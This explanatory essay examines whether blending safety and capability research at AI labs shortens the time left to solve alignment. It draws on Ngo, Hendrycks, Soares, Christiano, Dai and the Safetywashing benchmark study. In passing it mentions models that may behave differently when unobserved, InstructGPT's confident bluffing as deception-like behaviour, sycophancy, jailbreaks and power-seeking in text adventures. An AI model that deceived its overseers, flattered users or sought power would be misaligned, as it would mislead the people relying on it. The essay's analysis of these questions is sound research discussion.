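# How mixing safety and capability work inside AI labs may shorten the time left to solve alignment

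## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and each does both capability work and safety work. Capability work is research and engineering that enables models to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply, such as getting a model to finish a long programming job that it used to abandon halfway. Safety work is meant to reduce harm from AI. For example, a tester might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, then help build the filter that blocks the answer.

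Alignment research is one part of safety work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hardest when the system is more capable than its developers, because they can no longer judge its work well enough to correct it. An alignment researcher might study whether a model that behaves well in tests still does so when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

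Some everyday lab work is both safety and capability work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. People dislike abuse, so the model becomes less toxic. They also like clever, correct answers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that fine-tuning a model to please its users therefore also improves its reasoning, planning and coding.

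Some researchers argue that AI labs no longer keep safety and capability work apart, and that this shortens the time left to solve alignment. They say that work labelled as safety speeds up AI while less effort goes into alignment proper, so dangerous systems may arrive before anyone knows how to align them. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) draws on his years at DeepMind and OpenAI to argue that the distinction between alignment research and capability research "lost most of its meaning" over the past decade. Ngo does not assert the whole claim, however. He is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he distrusts his own ability to reason about effects on that scale. His firmer conclusion is that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power.

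### Organisational risk

The claim is one of several worries about how AI labs are run. Hendrycks and colleagues, then at the Center for AI Safety, sort the sources of AI catastrophe into four groups: people who deliberately use AI to do harm, races between companies or states, AI systems that escape human control, and organisational risk. Organisational risk comes from a developer's incentives, structure and culture rather than from a single technical fault.

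The cases are mostly accidents from other fields, chosen to show that disasters can happen without competitive pressure. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely faded. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag hid the lights that showed a valve's position, so the operators didn't notice that the valve was closed. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax because of poor maintenance and a procedural lapse, killing at least 66 people. In a smaller example from AI, OpenAI researchers cleaning up code flipped the sign of the reward used in training, and a model meant to give uplifting answers learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

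Most of this has nothing to do with conflation, which means treating safety and capability work as one thing. A lab that kept its safety staff separate could still flip a sign by mistake or have a model stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues address conflation when they argue that most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce overall risk. More intelligent models often do better on safety measures too, so a better safety score by itself is weak evidence that a method reduces risk. They argue that safety must improve *relative to* general capabilities, and that a lab should measure both before it credits a method with reducing risk. They wrote in 2023 that most organisations relied on intuition and appeals to authority instead.

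Suppose a training method halves a model's rate of toxic answers and also makes it much better at planning. The model is now politer but could do more damage if misused, so the lower rate is not enough to tell whether the world is safer. A tool that detects dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model does more to improve safety relative to capability, because it does not make the model better at writing code. Progress of this kind is called differential progress. A gain in capability that comes as a side effect of safety work is called a capability externality.

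The rule leaves out how much time is left to solve alignment. A project can satisfy the rule by advancing safety more than capability and still bring dangerous AI closer while much alignment work remains.

### Three kinds of conflation

People who complain that a lab "mixes" safety and capability may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

One is conflation of the label: someone calls capability work safety. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a method that improves a model's reasoning and that its developer advertises as bringing the model closer to human values, on the grounds that humans would rather the reasoning were correct. This is safetywashing, the presentation of a capability gain as progress in safety. (They use the word more widely, for any exaggeration of a commitment to safety. Later studies of benchmark scores tried to measure how much room there is for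 the narrower sort.)

Conflation of the work is harder to blame on anyone, because the same technique serves both safety and capabilities. Ngo's earlier essay *Defining alignment research* (2024) gives examples besides RLHF. Scalable oversight, which means developing ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check, can catch misbehaviour, but it can also produce better training data. In one experiment, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had passed as flawless. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, lets researchers inspect the model and also steer it towards more capable behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought even its research on abstract theories of agents might advance capabilities, so it kept that research secret.

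Another form of mixing is conflation of command, in which one manager is responsible for both safety and capability work. For example, OpenAI moved its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

A lab can mix safety and capability work in its labels, its techniques or its management, and any one of these can occur without the others. It could give its safety division full independence, and that division could still publish reasoning gains as safety results. It could openly describe RLHF as a product technique with safety benefits and keep safety and capability teams under separate chains of command, and RLHF would still serve both purposes. Or a single executive could run a training team and a testing team whose projects never overlap and whose reports describe them accurately. Separating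 the teams will therefore not stop RLHF from making models more useful, and accurate labels will not give a safety team the power to delay a launch.

### Where the boundary lies, if there is one

Judging whether capability work has been mislabelled as safety work requires a definition of safety work, and the field has not agreed on one. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions in *What Is AI Safety?*. The first, which they defend, counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The second restricts the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and so pushes bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and most proposals for regulation. They argue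 that the first conception best explains why such varied research forms one field, and that it would lead to less harm because funders and policymakers would weigh each project on its merits. They also fear that the second conception lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

Their preferred definition classifies research by its aim. RLHF counts as safety research under this definition, whatever else RLHF does, and they accept that one piece of work can belong to several fields.

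Ngo's 2024 essay argues that the effects of research are nearly useless for sorting it into alignment and capability work. Good research matters in areas nobody foresaw. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles for all of life. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since those who think alignment is very hard regard most existing work as useless or harmful. And most machine-learning research fits neither category, because it improves performance in some narrow domain. Ngo proposes sorting research by its character instead. Research counts more as alignment work the more it deals with a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and the more it explains the model's internal workings rather than its outputs. On a grid of these two measures, he places scaling up models in one corner and the abstract theory of agents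 in the opposite one, with RLHF in between on the first measure.

A reader in the discussion under *Defining alignment research* preferred a simpler definition, that alignment research is research done primarily to make AI aligned. Ngo replied that a team could then train a frontier model "so that we can study it" and call all of that work alignment research. He suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. The reader answered that motives are still easier to judge than long-run impact, since people usually state them.

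Ngo's objection seems right for deciding who gets credit or grants. For studying cause and effect, though, it works better to define safety work by its aim and then find out what the work did. If "safety work" meant only work that helps safety more than capability, the complaint that safety work speeds up capability at safety's expense would be false by definition.

Opponents of the claim go further and doubt that there is any real boundary between safety and capability work. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. The programmer intends it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with that intention. The overlap can also be beneficial. Boaz Barak's *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023) says that safety sometimes serves a company's commercial interest, though it is sometimes unrelated or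 opposed to it. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, so a firm has reason to fund the research that makes it reliable. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* cites past and present research that has advanced both at once, and encourages more of it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* adds that fairly ordinary capability work can make models more helpful for alignment research. If these arguments are right, a lab that kept its safety staff from using its best models would mostly get worse safety research.

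Much of this is common ground. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that a system's safety and its intelligence are intertwined. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* expects the same and lists it as the first obstacle. The disagreement is over the hardest part of the problem. Another reader, replying to *Alignment and capabilities* on the forum LessWrong, thinks the line between alignment and capabilities is quite sharp if "alignment" refers only to methods that keep working after AI becomes much more capable than people. Neither the chess program nor a chatbot that has learned to be polite involves alignment in that strict sense. But the strict definition is hard to apply to a given project, because nobody can yet test a method on an AI that capable.

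### The time margin and the links in the claim

The time margin is the time until AI would be dangerous if misaligned, minus the time still needed to solve alignment. If such AI is ten years away and alignment needs eight more years of work, the margin is two years. If the AI arrives three years sooner and alignment still needs eight years, alignment is solved a year too late.

Conflation could shrink the margin in several ways. Techniques from safety teams could speed up AI progress by making models more capable or easier to sell. People and computing power could move from real alignment work to projects that only carry its name, which would lengthen the time needed to solve alignment even if no model became more capable. False reassurance could also lead executives, investors or regulators to let a lab build or release a model sooner than they otherwise would. Conflating the work itself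 mainly speeds up AI progress, while a misleading label contributes more to diverting researchers and reassuring outsiders. A shared manager may affect all of these, depending on what the manager rewards.

The speed-up is the most discussed, and it holds only if five things are true.

1. Safety work raises capability. Training experiments bear on this directly: researchers apply an alignment method and test the model before and after. Statistics on how safety scores move with general ability help too, but they cannot show which caused which.

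2. The gain would not have come as soon anyway. This is a question about a history that did not happen, so the evidence is case histories: who had the idea, who else was close, and how quickly rivals followed. Ngo warns in *What just happened?* that such reasoning bends easily to suit the reasoner, because there are so many ways the past could have gone. He also notes that the "someone else" who would have done it was often another researcher with the same safety motives and the same excuse. A commenter on that essay supplies a case of restraint. His small research group discussed in early 2023 how language models lacked room to think on paper, and how software built around them could make them better agents. The group kept quiet about it. Both developments arrived regardless, and nobody can say whether the silence delayed them by a day.

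3. The lab's organisation causes the gain, or at least permits it. Company records and staff accounts are the main evidence, together with comparisons from industries that have kept safety staff independent for longer.

4. Dangerous AI arrives earlier as a result. A better chatbot in one year does not guarantee this. Some researchers argue that early progress uses up an overhang, meaning unused potential such as spare computing power, and so makes later progress slower and less abrupt. Theory and forecasts are all there is to go on, along with estimates of how much time particular advances cost.

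5. Alignment does not speed up as much. The evidence comes partly from theory about how much alignment work must happen in sequence, and more and more from tests that set AI agents to do alignment research and ordinary AI research and compare the results.

The consequences differ depending on which link is false. If the second is false, there is no speed-up, but safety work may still have lost people to projects that are safety work only in name. If the third is false, the margin may still be shrinking, but reorganising the labs would not stop it. The fifth determines whether the overall effect is positive or negative. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he wrote that the technical work of lab safety teams makes AI safer but also speeds up the whole field. He thought the safety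 benefits were worth the speed-up in many cases, but found the argument uncomfortable to live with day to day.

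## How faster AI progress cuts the time left for alignment, in theory

Irving's trade-off, safer models in exchange for a faster field, is easier to judge if both sides are in the same unit, and the natural unit is time. Call the two parts of the time margin T, the years until dangerous AI, and R, the years of alignment work still needed. The margin is then

M = T − R

and alignment comes in time if M is positive. Suppose that a piece of research brings dangerous AI forward by d years and shortens the remaining alignment work by r years. The new margin is

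(T − d) − (R − r) = M + r − d

so the research helps only if r is larger than d. A technique that saves alignment researchers six months but brings dangerous AI eight months closer costs the world two months.

Policy can also change T. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. In the formula, each year of delay adds a year to M, provided alignment research continues in the meantime.

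### Why "more alignment than capability" is not enough

Researchers also often defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capability. But r and d measure calendar time, and people who make this defence are usually counting results or effort. A lot of effort can leave R unchanged if something slower is delaying alignment.

The defence comes from an older principle, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since no ban would be fully effective. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing the introduction of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of helpful ones, above all any that offer protection from other technologies.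 He wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many powers could attack with it, and vaccines and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted in *Differential technological development*, recommends attention to "the relative speed with which different technologies are developed".

In all the examples, the defence has to exist before the weapon does. For AI, that means M must be positive. Someone who claims two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress is considering relative speed but not order, because dangerous AI can still arrive first even when the ratio is high. The claim also leaves out Bostrom's advice to slow the dangerous technology down.

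In the same 2002 passage, Bostrom called it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks at some point anyway. He did not use the principle to argue against AI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that the first alignment researchers treated the comparison between alignment and capability as only a background consideration. He thinks it became much more important once effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, began justifying research directions by their expected consequences.

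### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a toy model to show how a project with a very good ratio can still be fatal. Suppose that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run side by side, but each step in a chain depends on the one before, so a chain takes at least 25 years however many people are hired. This serial work sets R at 25. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the margin is one year.

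Suppose a research programme completes all 900 parallel person-years at once but brings AI two years closer. Nine-tenths of the work on alignment is then done, but the four chains are no shorter. R is still 25 while T has fallen to 24, so the margin is −1. In the formula, d is two years and r is zero.

The numbers are invented, and Soares says that his real picture is more complicated. He expects long chains because of the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein needed years of concentrated thought to reach general relativity. Fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, he argues, until a younger generation has the technical skill to see the problem clearly and a fresh enough view to replace those concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five frantic years at the end will not be enough, however many brilliant people join. As a rule of thumb, he considers work closer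 to parallel when it involves observing how current models behave, and closer to serial when it needs a good theory first.

Byrnes (2023) argues in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* that spreading counterintuitive ideas, building and debugging research tools, and training new staff all take calendar time, as theory does. Early safety results can also steer AI development towards designs that are easier to align, which is much harder once one design is nearly finished and developers are racing to complete it.

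One objection is that much alignment work isn't serial. A reader of Soares's argument pointed out that his examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering work can be divided among many people, as the speed of wartime technology development shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because engineers can work in parallel only once somebody knows what to build.

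Soares's conclusion depends on the serial part of the work finishing last, not on most of the work being serial. In his model, only a tenth of it is. Whether the serial part finishes last depends on how many people there are. If only 30 people work on the parallel pieces, they need six rounds of five years each, or 30 years. The parallel work then becomes the bottleneck, and the same bargain looks quite different.

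| People on the parallel work | Bargain taken? | T | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | No | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 180 | Yes | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| 30 | No | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| 30 | Yes | 24 | 25 | −1 |

With 30 people, the bargain improves the margin by three years, which is not enough. The dividing line in this model is 36 people, who would finish the parallel work in exactly 25 years. Anyone defending a project that speeds up AI therefore has to show that it relieves the current bottleneck.

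Treating alignment as one job with one completion date may also be a mistake. Another reader suggested that researchers might manage without a complete theory if their methods were always good enough for the next generation of models and they could use each aligned generation to help with the one after. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also divides the problem into stages, and says that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Each stage then has its own margin, and a negative margin at any stage is enough for disaster. This makes the 25-year chains less frightening, but it makes a few lost months more serious if they fall in the stage with the smallest margin. The employee puts much of their hope in AI systems that do alignment research.

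### What a lost month costs

Nobody knows T or R, so nobody knows M. Losing a month changes the outcome only if alignment would otherwise have been solved less than a month before it was needed. It makes no difference if the margin is ten years or minus ten years.

If M is uncertain, the chance of success is the probability that M is greater than zero. A small loss of time δ lowers that chance by about

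f(0) × δ

where f(0) is the probability density of M at zero, meaning the chance, per year of width, that the margin lies right around zero. Suppose that M could equally well be anything from −10 to +10 years. The density is then 1/20, or 0.05 per year. One lost month costs 0.05 × 1/12, which is about 0.4 percentage points of the chance of success. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of eight years gives nearly the same answer.

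These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pessimist centres that bell curve on −16 years, losing a month lowers the chance of success by only about 0.06 points, because success was unlikely either way. An optimist who centres it on +16 years gets the same small drop. The drop is largest for people who think the outcome is close.

### If alignment research needs capable models

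So far we have assumed that capability work can reduce R only by contributing directly to alignment. Sotala (2022) takes the opposite view in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*. Sotala gave up researching AI strategy because every conclusion depended on what advanced AI would look like, and nobody knew. Language models gave researchers something to work on. Redwood Research, a safety group, could study them for problems that might recur in stronger systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, produced confident nonsense much as a student bluffs through an exam, which gave researchers a concrete case of something like deception.

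Let A be the number of years until models are good enough to study, and suppose K years of essential alignment work can't start until then. Alignment then needs at least A + K years. If that work is the bottleneck, M = T − A − K, and success depends on whether the gap between studyable models and dangerous ones, T − A, is longer than K. Progress that brings both dates forward by a year leaves M unchanged, but M grows if studyable models move forward by more than dangerous ones do.

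A commenter on Sotala's essay asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on the problem, with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year with the right AI is worth w years without it, the longer schedule is worth 8 + 2w and the shorter one 6w. These are equal when w is 2, so a researcher who thinks that access to the right AI more than doubles the value of a year should prefer the shorter schedule.

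The comparison assumes that faster progress lengthens the period with the right models from two years to six. If it only brings the same two years forward, Byrnes argues, the effect is the same as putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for the lost years. Without the speedup, they could have spent those years on other useful work and still had the two years at the end. A critic in the comments replied that hardly anyone holds the crude view Byrnes attacks, and that the careful version claims a longer and more gradual final period. That correction is fair, but it makes the careful version depend on the claim that progress would be more gradual.

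A may also already lie in the past. If present models are good enough to study, making them stronger mostly reduces T. One of Sotala's readers said as early as 2022 that the case for more capability had been better before powerful language models existed, and that objection has become stronger as models have improved. Anyone who rejects it has to say which alignment problem today's models are too weak to show. Better access to models also does not guarantee understanding. Another reader compared most capability research to building an engine and noting only whether it ran better or worse than expected, and said that alignment needs sensors inside the engine. Sotala answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that does not exist yet.

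Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models this gap in more detail. It divides the time to launch into the years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is technically ready, and a deliberate pause between readiness and deployment. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is moderate before AGI is ready, very fast for weeks or months afterwards because researchers can finally test the real system, and still fast for about another year before it slows. For many settings in the model, the best policy is to hurry to AGI and then pause briefly. In one case where AGI would take five years by default, the best time to launch is after only 1.3 years.

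This is weaker support for acceleration than it looks. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, 170,000 of whom die each day, so every year of waiting means many deaths that a successful superintelligence might have prevented. Much of the reason to hurry comes from those deaths and from the better life he expects afterwards. If avoiding catastrophe were the only aim, the model would give no reason to rush the early years, because safety improves during them too. The argument also depends on the pause actually happening. Byrnes expects delay to be harder near the end, when powerful actors everywhere can see that a sprint might succeed. Soares shares this doubt, for reasons that include simultaneous discovery and poor computer security.

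### Overhangs

The best-known argument that AI progress now can leave more time later is that this progress uses up an overhang, such as spare computing power, that a new method might otherwise exploit in one sudden jump.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, made this case in several forms. He argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. He would also rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because it's harder to scale up quickly from an already enormous budget. And he thought that low investment in language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, left easy improvements to be made in a later surge of investment.

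On the last of these, Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents might give back half a day later, though he was open to anything from zero to 0.9 of a day. He also thought that a day near the end, when researchers can study powerful systems and governments are paying attention, was worth perhaps two days at the time of writing. If a share c of the lost time comes back, and late time is worth w times as much as early time, the trade breaks even when c × w = 1. His central guesses of 0.5 and 2 meet this condition exactly. If only a fifth of the time comes back, late time must be worth five times as much to break even. Christiano was accordingly ambivalent about faster progress on agents, and said he would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

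Christiano also noted a limit on this argument. Speeding up every input to AI by one day must bring AI exactly one day closer, so the time given back must average zero across all inputs. If early work on agents gives time back, early work on something else must use up more time than it seems to. He thought that software tended to give time back and hardware tended to use up extra.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that people in AI safety forgot this limit. They picked whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other constraint would slow things down later. But others used the same excuse to loosen the other constraints, including algorithms, investment, public understanding, and even visas for AI researchers. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in safety has yet decided to work on.

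Hardware was the constraint most likely to hold, because chip factories take years to build. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that it would. First, AI has attracted so much capital that the supply of hardware is less fixed than it seemed. AI accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Second, several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that progress keeps accelerating without new chips. If that can happen, a chip shortage will not slow the last stage of progress, and the time lost by using up the hardware overhang will not be regained. Ngo doesn't expect such a singularity himself, but he argues that people who do cannot also rely on the hardware argument. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in 2023 because he thought the world already had more than enough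 computing power for AGI once somebody found the right algorithms.

Ngo's answer works well against the hardware version. It is weaker against the claim that early exposure to capable AI prompts governments and researchers to act, because that benefit doesn't require later progress to slow down. But to help, early exposure would still have to reduce R or lead to a policy that raises T, and defenders of the claim would need to show that the reaction outweighs the time lost.

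*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the more practical difficulty that using up an overhang means discovering a capability, so the two cannot be told apart in advance. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of users knew the trick for a few years before labs began training models to do it, and Conjecture thinks the lag slowed progress considerably. A commenter said closing an overhang would be clearly safe if a button could perform half of the remaining capability research at once, then halt all such research for exactly as long as the button saved, after which everything would continue as before. Alignment researchers would gain years with better models and lose nothing. Real research draws in money and gives people new ideas, so it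 doesn't halt afterwards.

### "Someone else would have done it"

If a rival would have made the same advance three months later, d is at most three months, however important the advance. This is the right way to measure d for a single decision. Christiano adds that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capability should usually be small.

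In its essay, Conjecture disputes both the premise and the arithmetic. It argues that few people work at the frontier, and that an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the others for years. It also argues that small gains compound, because progress within one approach to AI tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential until the approach is exhausted. A slight speedup early in that curve makes a large difference later.

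Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that compounding adds nothing to the time lost. The mathematics bears him out. Suppose that capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself, dC/dt = kC, and that a discovery multiplies C by 1 + g. The field then reaches any later threshold sooner by

ln(1 + g) / k

which does not depend on how far away the threshold is. If capability doubles every year, a sudden 10% gain saves about seven weeks, whether dangerous AI is three years off or fifteen. The absolute gap in capability keeps growing, but the gap in time stays the same. Shah's rule is to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain, and it holds for any growth law in which the pace depends only on the level already reached, S-curves included. Indeed, if an S-curve flattens out before AI becomes dangerous, a push along it may hardly change T at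 all.

Conjecture's worry still applies in a different form, because a discovery can raise the pace of progress as well as the level of capability. Suppose that AI would become dangerous after ten more annual doublings, and that a successful product attracts enough money to make the doublings permanently 5% faster. Dangerous AI then arrives almost six months sooner, or almost three months sooner if only five doublings remained. In the comments, one of the essay's defenders gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year to about $12 billion after a decade. Shah asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars, and why the same discovery would be worth as much if it came later. The example is relevant to T only if the extra money speeds up progress. Whether chatbots trained with RLHF attracted money that did so is a historical question.

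Correct estimates of each decision's effect can still mislead a whole community. Suppose four labs could each release the same technique, a month apart. If only the first held back, the technique would come out one month later, so each lab in turn can say that its own restraint would achieve almost nothing. If all four held back, the delay might be years. Conjecture makes this point about alignment researchers in general, and Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT a coordination failure of this kind.

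Christiano points out that critics can also overestimate these effects. People have credited large accelerations to OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's investment, and particular papers and product releases. If each mattered as much as its critics say, he argues, together they would explain far more progress than has occurred. It is worth checking for both errors, since the progress goes unexplained if every lab rounds its own effect down to zero, while critics who count each effect in full will count the same months several times.

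The effect on T also depends on the kind of research. Soares expects that mainstream ideas will probably affect T, but only slightly, because somebody else would think of them within months or a few years. An obscure theoretical idea will probably not advance capability, but if it does, others may not have been close to finding it.

### When safety work makes a system fit to deploy

Safety work could raise risk even if it never made a model more capable. Developers hold back a system that looks unsafe. Once research removes the visible faults, they no longer have that reason to wait, and they deploy the system with whatever faults remain.

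Suppose a company will tolerate a 5% chance that its system causes a catastrophe. This is more than the public would accept, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The system carries a 20% risk, so the company keeps it in the lab. Safety researchers then reduce the risk to 4%, and the company deploys it. The system is much safer, but deploying it raises the danger to the world from nearly nothing to 4%. If a rival would otherwise have released a system as risky as the original, the research reduces the danger instead.

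Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies this to the choice of which problems to work on. Some problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment until the problems seem solved. Illegible problems are too obscure or too hard to understand to stop deployment. Working on a legible problem brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so Dai considers the expected value of that work low or negative.

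Suppose a system will be technically ready in three years, but its legible problems will take six years to solve and its illegible ones five. If leaders wait until the legible problems are solved, they deploy the system in year six, a year after researchers solve the illegible ones. If extra effort solves the legible problems two years faster, leaders deploy in year four, a year before the illegible problems are solved. The margin falls from 1 year to −1, as in Soares's model, without any gain in capability.

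The example assumes that leaders will delay deployment until the legible problems are solved. A commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would deploy the system in year three regardless, solving legible problems cannot bring deployment forward and only removes some of the danger. Dai's argument therefore applies mainly to careful developers.

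Work on legible problems may also shorten the work on less legible ones. As Dai summarises Christiano's position, researchers may have to align present models before they can learn to align much stronger ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems to which this does not apply. He recommends instead making obscure problems understandable to the people who decide on deployment. He rates success at this almost as highly as solving the problem, because leaders who can see a danger have a reason to delay deployment.

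## What benchmark studies show about safety scores

The claimed speed-up starts when safety work makes models more capable. Researchers can look for signs of this in benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as skill in mathematics, while others measure properties that their makers associate with safety, such as truthfulness. If the most capable models also get the best safety scores, a developer can raise its safety scores just by building a more capable model.

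*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often safety scores behave this way. Most of the team was from the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks came up with the idea for the study.

### How the method works

The researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If B is the rescaled table and v is the list of weights, with squares that add up to 1, the models' capability scores are

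B × v

For each safety benchmark, the researchers set up the scores so that higher means safer. They then compute the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores, which measures how closely the models' ranking on safety matches their ranking on capability. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with four models, two capability tests and three safety tests. A jailbreak is an input written to get around a model's refusals, and sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

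| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Freedom from sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.93 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 70 | −0.12 | 45 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.12 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 1.93 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

After rescaling, model D is 1.34 standard deviations above average in maths and 1.39 above average in reading. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, both weights are 1/√2, so D's capability score is (1.34 + 1.39)/√2, or 1.93. The tests have a correlation of 0.87, so the shared component explains (1 + 0.87)/2, or about 93%, of the variance.

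When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6Σu² / (n(n² − 1))

where u is the gap between a model's ranks on the two measures and n is the number of models. On truthfulness, only B and C change places, so Σu² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Jailbreak resistance comes out at 0 and freedom from sycophancy at −0.8. Four models are far too few for a real study. If safety had nothing to do with capability, a third of all possible orderings would still give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other.

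### What Ren and colleagues found

Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks to analyse 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and, separately, 26 chat models, which were further trained to follow instructions. The shared component explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models.

They express correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models. These are some of the results for chat models:

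| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that a judge prefers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
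| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not seeking power in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Freedom from sycophancy | Model-written tests | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with capability. The list includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use both in experiments on scalable oversight. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so a more knowledgeable model gets a worse score almost by construction.

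The team also compared safety scores with the computation used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it. The pattern was similar, with training computation correlating at 83.1% with TruthfulQA scores and 91.6% with QuALITY scores. A developer could therefore expect to improve on these tests by using more computation in training, without any new safety technique.

Tests of apparently similar properties often gave very different results. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave better in the text adventures. Scores on older robustness tests, which used tricky or altered questions, rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure which safety problems are separate from capability, because verbal arguments are a poor guide.

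Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a safety score tracks capability. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0.21, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, where lower is better. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

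### Three sources of safetywashing

A high correlation makes safetywashing possible, and Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why it happens. First, people tend to count work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, even when it would look like an ordinary capability paper with a different framing and author list. Second, a company under pressure from the public or regulators can improve its image by reporting rising safety scores that mostly reflect a more capable model. Third, researchers who want safety grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety research.

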